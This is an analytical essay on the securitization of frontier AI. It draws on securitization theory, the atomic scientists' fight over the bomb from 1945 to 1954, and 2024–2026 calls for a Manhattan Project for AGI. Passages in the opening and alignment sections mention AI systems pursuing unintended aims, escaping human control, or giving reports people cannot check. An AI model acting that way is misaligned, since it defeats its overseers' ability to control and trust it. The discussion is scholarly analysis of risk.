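# Frontier AI as a national security matter: defense contracts, the race with China, and what becomes of catastrophic-risk concerns

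## What it means to make AI a national security matter

Since 2024, military and intelligence services, especially those of the United States, have come to treat the most capable artificial intelligence systems as a matter of national security. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys these systems from the companies that build them, and American officials describe AI development as a contest with China that their country must win. Some researchers had already spent years warning of a different danger, that AI might kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. Political scientists have methods for studying what happens to such warnings once security services take an interest in the subject, though they developed most of these methods to study other issues, such as migration and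 epidemics.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build them. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. This could happen through misuse, such as a group using a model to help design a pathogen, or through misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment was already one of the most discussed dangers among researchers of human extinction when *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) appeared. Safety advocates are the researchers and organisations outside the military and intelligence services who work to reduce these risks. Their best-known text is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. *Superintelligence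 Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, quotes it in full. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and does not mention any country.

### Security by declaration

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, developed the idea from 1989 on, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call the group the Copenhagen School.

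Wæver objected to the assumptions that threats exist as security problems before anyone names them and that more security is always better. He took his alternative from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can perform an action by saying something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that, in the same way, a state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so."

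The 1998 book breaks the process into parts. A speaker, usually a political leader or government body but sometimes a lobby or pressure group, names a threat and a referent object, which is the thing in danger and worth protecting, such as a state or a nation. An audience has to accept both the claim and an exceptional measure that ordinary procedure would not allow. The textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, applies this scheme to the Covid-19 pandemic. When Emmanuel Macron proclaimed France to be "at war" in March 2020, he was the speaker, the virus was the threat, the nation and its citizens were the referent objects, the French public was the audience, and lockdown was the exceptional measure. Sweden's leaders faced the same virus but mostly avoided such language.

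None of this implies that the threat is imaginary, since the virus killed people in Sweden too. Securitization theorists set aside how bad a danger is and ask what follows when someone with authority describes it as a security threat. This approach is useful for AI because informed people disagree widely about the danger. One can trace how a government made AI a security matter without first settling whether it should have.

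Making the claim is only an attempt, which the book calls a securitizing move. A move can fail, and the speaker's standing and the circumstances of the moment both affect whether it succeeds. It is less clear what counts as success. On Baele and Thomson's reading, the audience must accept both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel (2007) quotes before criticising the theory for vagueness, requires only that a political community come to treat something as an existential threat, making a call for exceptional measures possible. On this looser definition, a much-discussed proposal for a crash AI programme might already count. The stricter one is easier to check against documents, which can show whether the body with the power to grant the measure did so.

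That in turn requires knowing who the audience is. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* discusses a complaint by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka that researchers cannot judge between rival explanations while the audience stays unspecified. With AI, the audience could be any of several groups. Congress votes money, courts hear challenges, and companies have to hand over the models, so a firm can be both the supplier of the technology and an audience whose consent the government needs. The general public may see very little of it. According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), people put up little resistance to abstract portrayals of a threat when they have no direct experience to compare them with. China raises a further difficulty because the theory was developed around European democracies.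 Baele and Thomson cite Juha Vuori's work, which found the theory usable in China, but only with different ideas of what an audience is and what counts as extraordinary politics.

The Copenhagen School regards securitization as mostly bad because it narrows the room for disagreement, and Wæver warned that power holders can always use it to gain control over an issue. It can also feed what Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes as the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, others cannot tell whether it is preparing for defence or attack, and their precautions leave everyone less safe. Other scholars think the school overstates the harm. Rita Floyd has tried to specify when securitizing an issue would be morally right, and others hold that a genuine emergency may require it. Safety advocates cannot easily stay out of this argument, since many of them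 believe that AI is such an emergency and that ordinary politics is too slow for it.

### Security by routine

A rival account from French sociology, known as the Paris School, puts much less weight on speeches. Didier Bigo, its central figure, holds that security need not concern survival or urgency. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay Bigo co-wrote, locates security in the everyday work of police, soldiers, customs officers, intelligence staff and the private companies that serve them. These people carry habits and tools from one problem to the next, and a practice can push in a direction that nobody planned. For example, *International Political Sociology. Internal Security as Transnational Power Fields* describes how European police networks formed around terrorism and organised crime and then extended, step by step, to borders and intelligence.

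In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) tested the two accounts against the treatment of migrants in France after the Cold War. Politicians made many speeches about the threat. Charles Pasqua, interior minister from 1993 to 1995, said that France had to fight clandestine immigration urgently or see its national cohesion explode. But officials were detaining migrants before he took office, and even before a law authorised it in July 1992. The number detained grew from about 3,900 in 1992 to more than 7,000 in 1998, although asylum applications had fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992. It kept growing after a Socialist government came in during 1997 and softened the language. When a freighter carrying 910 Turkish Kurds ran aground on the Riviera in February 2001, the authorities turned a military base into a detention centre within hours, though the prime minister made no speech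 about a threat to France.

In the French case, an analysis that looked only at declarations would have missed the start of the practice and mistaken the milder speeches of 1997 for a retreat. Bourbeau also criticizes theories based only on routine, which have trouble explaining sudden change. They also give little guidance on which practices count as security practices, such as why the Pentagon's purchases of spreadsheets don't.

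Explaining how AI became a security matter takes both accounts, the one based on speeches and the one based on routine. A contract can settle what the armed forces may do with a model, security clearances determine which engineers may read a test result, and a procurement rule can shut a supplier out of government work. Officials can do all of this without declaring an emergency, and together these measures may matter more than any speech. But a president or defence secretary can also break with routine abruptly, and then the words, the audience and the claim of exceptional danger need explaining. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that securitization theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but explains poorly how institutions then act on the threat, which depends heavily on local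 institutions. Routine can lock in what a speech began, or a speech can justify an existing routine. Bourbeau suggests asking how the two reinforce each other rather than which comes first.

### Threats to humanity, and the way back to ordinary politics

The 2023 statement on extinction makes a claim on behalf of all humanity, and the original theory had little room for such claims. In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state and that "global security" was an unclear term with no tradition behind it. By the time of *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), he and Barry Buzan had softened this position. Their earlier work had focused on states and similar groups, partly because claims on behalf of the whole world struggle to find an audience. They now proposed the term macrosecuritization for cases where the thing to be protected is larger than one state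 and may be humanity itself.

Barack Obama's speech of 16 September 2014 on Ebola is an example of macrosecuritization, in which a danger is treated as a security threat to all of humanity. He called the epidemic a potential threat to "global security", and the exceptional measure was a US military command centre in Liberia under an American general. He also said he had made the outbreak a *national* security priority. The aim was to protect the world, but one state supplied the money, orders and soldiers. Any appeal on behalf of humanity is likely to depend on states in this way, since humanity has no army of its own. Macrosecuritization can also fail outright, and Nathan Sears has studied why states so often decline to treat such dangers as security threats.

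Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue leaves emergency mode and returns to ordinary bargaining. Wæver's example is détente in Europe. During the Cold War, the governments of Eastern Europe regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the system, which gave them a pretext for suppressing it. West German leaders under Willy Brandt accepted the existing order for the time being, reasoning that regimes facing fewer threats would have fewer excuses. Long negotiations over human rights and "interference" then became, in effect, negotiations over how much those regimes could treat as a security matter. Wæver thinks détente softened the regimes, but he does not credit it with the revolutions of 1989. He thinks that in 1989 nobody at the top was willing to issue the usual call to order. That was a failed securitization, which can end an emergency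 much faster than negotiation does.

### What can happen to a warning

Displacement occurs when a security framing takes attention, money or authority away from catastrophic risk. Absorption occurs when security bodies adopt some catastrophic-risk concerns as their own, often in a narrower form. Access is a separate matter. It means having a way into decision-making, through seats on official bodies, hearings, clearances, meetings or the right to test models.

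Speeches about China are weak evidence of displacement. Better evidence would be a shifted budget, a team closed or reassigned, a risk dropped from an official list, or an official citing national security as the reason for refusing a safety rule. The dates matter too, because a government may have lost interest in catastrophic risk before anyone made the security argument. Evidence of absorption would be a security body funding or carrying out work on a danger that safety advocates had raised, but one then has to compare that work with what they asked for.

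The comparison is often uneven, and Wæver's remarks on the environment help explain why. He observed that after 1989, security establishments that had been suspicious of non-military threats began to welcome them, partly to stay relevant. But pollution fits badly into a field that formed around one side trying to impose its will on another, because nobody intends it. By the same logic, security bodies would take up some AI dangers more readily than others. A foreign spy who steals a model, or a terrorist who misuses one, is a familiar kind of enemy. Misalignment looks more like an accident, at least until an AI system starts to behave like an adversary, so one would expect security bodies to take it up late or not at all. The proposals that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews offer some support for this. They include securing computing power, protecting model weights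 (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and building technical barriers against misuse.

Displacement and absorption can occur together, and the history of HIV/AIDS is the clearest case outside AI. Baele and Thomson report Stefan Elbe's finding that treating the epidemic as a security threat could raise awareness and bring in resources. It also favoured national responses over international cooperation and pushed the response "away from civil society toward military and intelligence organizations". Neither "co-opted" nor "taken seriously at last" would describe both effects.

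Access leaves more of a paper trail, in membership lists, witness lists and testing agreements, but it is easy to misread. Some of it is secret. *High vs. Low AGI* points out that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part, so an advocate may gain a clearance just as the public becomes less able to follow the subject. Access is also not the same as influence. In France, aid organisations won partial entry to the migrant detention centres in 1995 and somewhat more in 1998, but the number of detainees kept rising in those years.

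Three questions therefore apply to every case, from the atomic bomb to the AI contracts of the 2020s:

1. Who declared what to be under threat, and what exceptional measure followed? If no measure followed, the declaration was only an attempt. If a measure came without a declaration, the place to look is routine.
2. Which catastrophic-risk concerns did the government drop, which did it keep, and which did it narrow? The answer can differ between misuse and misalignment within one agency.
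3. Who gained access to decisions, and who lost it? Companies, safety advocates, legislators and the military can move in different directions at once.

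## The atomic scientists and the government, 1945–1954

People who disagree about most of AI policy cite the same precedent, the atomic bomb. Advocates of a crash AI programme borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for instance, quotes a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Safety advocates tend to look to the project's scientists, who tried to prevent a nuclear arms race and mostly failed.

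Those scientists had helped make the bomb a security matter. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Szilard also urged fellow physicists not to publish their results on nuclear fission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews a study by Katja Grace, who found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success and that the secrecy campaign probably contributed to later censorship. By 1945 that censorship extended to documents Szilard had signed.

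### Warnings from inside the project

Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Manhattan Project continued with Japan as the target. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it as soon as possible and without warning. A panel of four physicists linked the project's scientists to the committee: Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Compton oversaw the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and briefed its staff on 2 June, which led to "a flurry of activity" (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). By 11 June, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck had written a reply.

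Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, rejected three ways the United States might protect itself alone. Secrecy would work for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists already understood the basic facts. Trying to control the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and a rival who feared falling behind would be more tempted to strike first. The remaining option was an international agreement, which depended on trust. They thought a sudden attack on a Japanese city would destroy that trust, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the allies and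 the American public approved.

The committee also argued, for readers who thought an agreement impossible, that the United States should delay the start of any arms race, because the country needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile and would gain by keeping others unsure whether the bomb worked. This argument appealed to national advantage to support a policy meant to protect every country. The committee estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

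Franck took the document to Washington on 12 June. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives a quick end to the war would save, and that without military use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. The four physicists on the panel then advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. Wikipedia's *Franck Report* dates the Interim Committee's refusal to change course to 21 June. Committee members also had practical worries, above all that a demonstration might fail when the Army had only two or three bombs. The Army kept the Franck Report secret until early 1946 and censored the copies. The scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, but the censor changed this to a thousand times.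 He also inked out one sentence.

Szilard tried to reach Truman directly. He wrote a first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, on 3 July, asking Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It had 59 signatures, but he never submitted it. To win wider support he wrote a milder text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which he and 69 others signed on 17 July. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. They also warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in continuous danger of annihilation.

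Since the petition was secret, Szilard could not legally publish it, and he had to send it up through the Army officers he was trying to overrule. Compton handed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, an administrator of the project, and it reached the War Department only at the beginning of August. According to Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, had already written to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, and the FBI was following Szilard. According to the museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

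### A victory in Congress

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the scientists could talk about the bomb in public, and they suddenly had an audience. Groups formed at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and elsewhere, and in November they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946. *Converging Risks* (2026), the federation's study of AI and global security, traces its lineage to these scientists.

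The atomic scientists' first target was a bill that War Department lawyers had drafted and that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, allowed serving officers to fill those posts, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May held one day of public hearings, then reluctantly added a second. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. The opposition came mainly from lower-ranking scientists who did not sit on any advisory panel. They went to Washington, briefed legislators and reporters, and recruited church, labour and civic groups. They called the bill "military control", which overstated what the text said but identified a real risk in it.

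Truman dropped his support for the bill. A new Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser, wrote a rival bill that created five full-time civilian commissioners and gave the government ownership of fissile material. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada nearly defeated McMahon's bill, and to save it he accepted a military liaison committee and much stricter secrecy. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army the following January.

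The campaign succeeded because the issue was before Congress, where public pressure counts, and because the scientists could explain something that legislators urgently wanted to understand. But the Act also created "restricted data", which covered weapon design and the production of fissile material. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government, unless the Commission released it. As a result, the public could see little of what the civilians now running the programme were deciding.

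### The failure of international control

While Congress argued, the State Department worked on the agreement that Franck's committee had wanted. Under Secretary Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, published their plan in March 1946, with Oppenheimer as its main technical author. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspection alone would fail because countries running their own plants could always divert material. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants, leaving only harmless work to nations. If a country seized a plant, the others would have early warning.

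Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had added automatic punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all stockpiles first. In July the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

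Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, at least for a time. According to the review of the nuclear analogy, they blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War hostility, governments' attachment to sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux, whom the same review covers, thinks Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Both explanations suggest that a fairer plan might have had some chance. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the bomb's history, gives less reason to think so. A summary of the article, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded and says that Stalin seems never even to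 have considered international control. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme on 20 August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, which supports the more pessimistic view.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

The 1946 Act gave scientists an official channel to the new Commission through a General Advisory Committee, whose members chose Oppenheimer as chairman. After the Soviet test of 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In October the eight members present advised unanimously against it. No workable design existed, and the effort would take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs. Six of them added that the weapon should never be produced because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Fermi and Isidor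 Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in renouncing the weapon.

Supporters of the bomb, among them the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the Soviet Union would build one regardless. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it intolerable that Moscow might have it alone. McMahon, who had written civilian control into law, now lobbied for the programme. The debate was almost entirely secret, and the public got its first hint when Senator Johnson, the sponsor of the defeated 1945 bill, let it slip on television. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes and announced that the work would go ahead.

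The committee thought American restraint was worth trying partly because the existing stockpile could deter the Soviets from using a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen such restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account is strong evidence against Fermi and Rabi's hope for a mutual pledge, but it doesn't refute the committee's narrower claim that the United States could have waited safely.

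Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant with a security clearance. In December 1953, after a former congressional aide said he was probably a Soviet agent, President Eisenhower cut off his access to secret material. The letter of charges came from Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the Commission's general manager. It listed Oppenheimer's left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

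In the spring of 1954 a three-member board heard the case in private, and Oppenheimer's lawyer, who had no clearance, had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access. The Commission agreed on 29 June by four votes to one, a day before his contract ran out. The government had a serious concern, because Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. But the Commission had known of this when it cleared him in 1947. By 1954 the politics around him had changed, including over his record on the hydrogen bomb. In its final ruling the Commission dropped that issue and relied on his character and associations. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

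After 1954 Oppenheimer could still lecture freely, but he could no longer read the documents he needed to make an informed objection. The hearing also showed other advisers that an unwelcome recommendation could be used as evidence against them.

### Nathan Sears's explanation

Nathan Sears used this history to ask why governments so often fail to act on threats to humanity as a whole. He defended his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died in a fire the following March. The dissertation's abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing accounts of a danger. In one, humanity needs protection and the remedy is for all the great powers to show restraint. In the other, the nation needs protection from a rival state. Sears argued that attempts at macrosecuritization, or getting a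 danger treated as a threat to all humanity, fail when the national account prevails among the great powers, because "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

Nathan Sears counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue declared a threat to humanity and proposed a way out, but states did not do enough to reduce the danger. He surveyed some cases briefly and studied three closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk who knew Sears, lists the results in *Nathan Sears* (2023). The great powers agreed to extraordinary action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on international control of atomic energy, climate change, a ban on nuclear weapons, AI or the loss of biodiversity. Sears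 explained the difference by the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups promoting each account of the threat, and what leaders believed about it.

This fits the events of 1946 well, but it is hard to generalise from them. Three close cases cannot separate the effects of three explanatory factors, and the AI case was still open when he judged it a failure, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The definition of failure also includes the outcome that the theory is supposed to explain. If inadequate action counts as proof that the national account won, the theory cannot be proved wrong. Testing it requires independent evidence of which account leaders held at the time.

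Other scholars also dispute Sears's coding. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thinks Sears should have included the limits on missile defences, on which the superpowers cooperated. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to treat nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity has succeeded, although Sears counted non-proliferation and nuclear winter as successes.

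Some of the successes also seem to have served ordinary national interests. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, his advisers thought them of little use to a country with nuclear bombs and dangerous in the hands of poorer ones. Boudreaux similarly argues that the superpowers agreed on the non-proliferation treaty once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the bomb's spread. If so, a national security argument can support restraint when powerful states have to give up little. Restraint failed in 1946 because the United States would have had to give up its monopoly and the Soviet Union its bomb programme. Sears's work gives good reason to expect rivalry to defeat agreements that require large sacrifices, but much weaker reason to think that national security framing always does harm.

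### The three questions, and the fit with AI

The warning about Germany in 1939 led to a secret weapons project, and the warning about the Soviet Union in 1949 led to the hydrogen bomb. The 1945 warning that atomic weapons threatened every nation led to a diplomatic proposal but no exceptional measures. Routine also mattered, since wartime secrecy rules continued after the war and became law in a statute the scientists had campaigned for.

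The government absorbed one part of the scientists' concern, in a narrower form, and displaced the rest. It took the spread of the bomb to other countries very seriously and tried to prevent it by withholding information, even from Britain. But it gave up on preventing the arms race itself, which had been the Franck committee's first priority.

The scientists' access to policymakers rose and fell. While the Army needed their work, they had access only through a panel that disagreed with most of the petitioners. In 1946 they got what they wanted by going to Congress and the public. After that, the most influential of them worked inside a system that could exclude them one at a time, without a public argument over the policy they opposed.

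The comparison with AI is weakest on this third question. In the 1940s the state owned the laboratories, the uranium and the finished bombs, so officials could end a scientist's part in the work by withdrawing a clearance. Private companies build frontier AI, and the government has to buy it, regulate it or compel its owners to hand it over. A company can refuse a contract, which the Metallurgical Laboratory's staff could hardly do, and a safety researcher it shuts out can sometimes find a comparable system at another firm. But a company also has shareholders and competitors, so its objections to a government's plans may serve its own interests as well as the public's.

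*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* collects other differences that critics have raised. AI has uses across the economy, so a ban or an international monopoly would interfere with ordinary industry, which the Acheson–Lilienthal plan meant to leave alone. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and inspectors have no equivalent of a uranium mine to guard, though advanced computer chips come closest. Experts also disagree much more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima it was clear that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, so the scientists could spend their time in Washington arguing about who should control it.

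## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, 2024–2026

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that the US government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by about 2028. People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, the essays brought the idea into the mainstream. Within eighteen months a commission advising Congress had recommended such a project, and the energy secretary and the president had borrowed the Manhattan Project's name.

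### Aschenbrenner's argument

In the opening essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner rates OpenAI's GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, at the level of a smart high-schooler. He explains the jump by three trends. Companies were using about three times more computing power each year, and better algorithms were getting about three times more out of the same power. Together, these two trends gave roughly a tenfold gain a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could carry out longer tasks. If the trends held, he expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which made AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". He thought AI systems could then take over AI research and go from roughly human level to far beyond it in perhaps less than a year, a process he calls an intelligence explosion.

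An early reply in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objected that this argument treats the success of deep learning, the method behind these systems, as inevitable. Surveyed AI researchers had estimated that work like their own would not have an even chance of being automated until around 2060, and even a ten-year delay would call for different policies. The objection has since lost some force. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained supporting evidence or remained on track. This record is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, which the rest of the argument relies on.

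Aschenbrenner's next premise, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The Gulf War is good evidence about weapons an army already has, but much poorer evidence about how fast AI could design, test and build new ones. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow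 things down.

He also holds that American companies cannot protect their AI systems from theft, and that a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole system. In *Lock Down the Labs* he argues that unpublished training methods matter even more than weights in the short run, because stealing them could give the same advantage as a computing cluster ten times larger or more. Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps the most secure of the companies, admitted to being at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a crash effort by the companies, China could probably steal the model weights if it made this its top priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below ten per cent. Much of the argument depends on that estimate, which readers cannot check. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls all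 the leading American companies "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

From these premises Aschenbrenner concludes that the government will step in, as it did abruptly in the Covid-19 pandemic after weeks of complacency. In the scenario he describes in *The Project*, officials grow frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system helps a novice make a biological weapon, and the companies "voluntarily" merge their work. Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government need not literally nationalise the companies. They might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, under contract or in a joint venture.

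Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but he also calls a government project the only sane option and says that starting early would be better than starting late, so his forecast is also a recommendation. A reader could accept that security agencies will get involved and still doubt that they should hurry.

### The place of alignment

At OpenAI, Aschenbrenner worked on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In *Superalignment* he calls it an unsolved but solvable technical problem and says misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, wars, and dictatorships that nobody could overthrow.

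He still takes the danger seriously. Companies train their models partly by having people rate the answers, and this breaks down when the raters cannot judge the work, such as a million lines of code in a programming language the model invented. His "default plan" is to use improved versions of current methods to align systems slightly smarter than people, and then have those systems do the research needed to align their successors. He finds it terrifying that in an intelligence explosion all this would have to happen within months, while people relied on reports from systems they could not check.

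Aschenbrenner argues that the United States needs a lead over China partly to make AI safe. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to fix a safety problem, which it could not do with a lead of two months. He calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because any country that secretly broke the treaty might gain a permanent advantage. He wants democracies to win first and then offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Under this plan, the joint slowdown that some safety advocates want would come only after the race is over.

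### The Commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report with 32 recommendations. The top one was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission used AGI to mean systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission also wanted the executive branch to have multi-year contracting authority for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary to give the project priority for supplies.

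The evidence for a race to AGI was thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's judgment that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That judgment covers a range of technologies and does not establish that Beijing had a crash programme for AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal to Reuters. He argued that countries first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the balance of power. This explains why a race would matter, but not whether China was running one.

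The Commission's recommendations contained nothing on AI safety, alignment or evaluation. Like Aschenbrenner, the Commission called for a race, but it left out his argument that a lead would give time for work on safety.

Congress did not set up the programme. The Commission can only advise, although The Decoder's headline credited the idea to Congress. When Dubach reviewed the predictions in May 2026, the companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars in spending, and the government had not started a project under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Some of Aschenbrenner's dates are 2028 or later, so the prediction could still come true.

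### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. His department runs Oak Ridge and the other national laboratories that grew out of the wartime bomb project, so the comparison also supported the department's own role.

President Trump gave the department that role on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The preamble describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The White House's press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead named the Apollo Program as the inspiration, which is a better comparison for what the order does.

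It directs the energy secretary to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI tools in one research platform. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, 90 days to identify available computing power, and 120 days to choose initial data and models. A review of robotic laboratories was due within 240 days. The secretary had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. Companies and universities can take part through research agreements, prize competitions and fellowships.

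The order provides no new money, and it makes the whole Mission subject to "the availability of appropriations", which only Congress can approve. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of American economic output, which would be about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that companies had already committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, a private venture to build data centres, mainly in Texas. Since private investors were already spending on that scale, a state project would mainly add secrecy, legal compulsion and a single chain of command.

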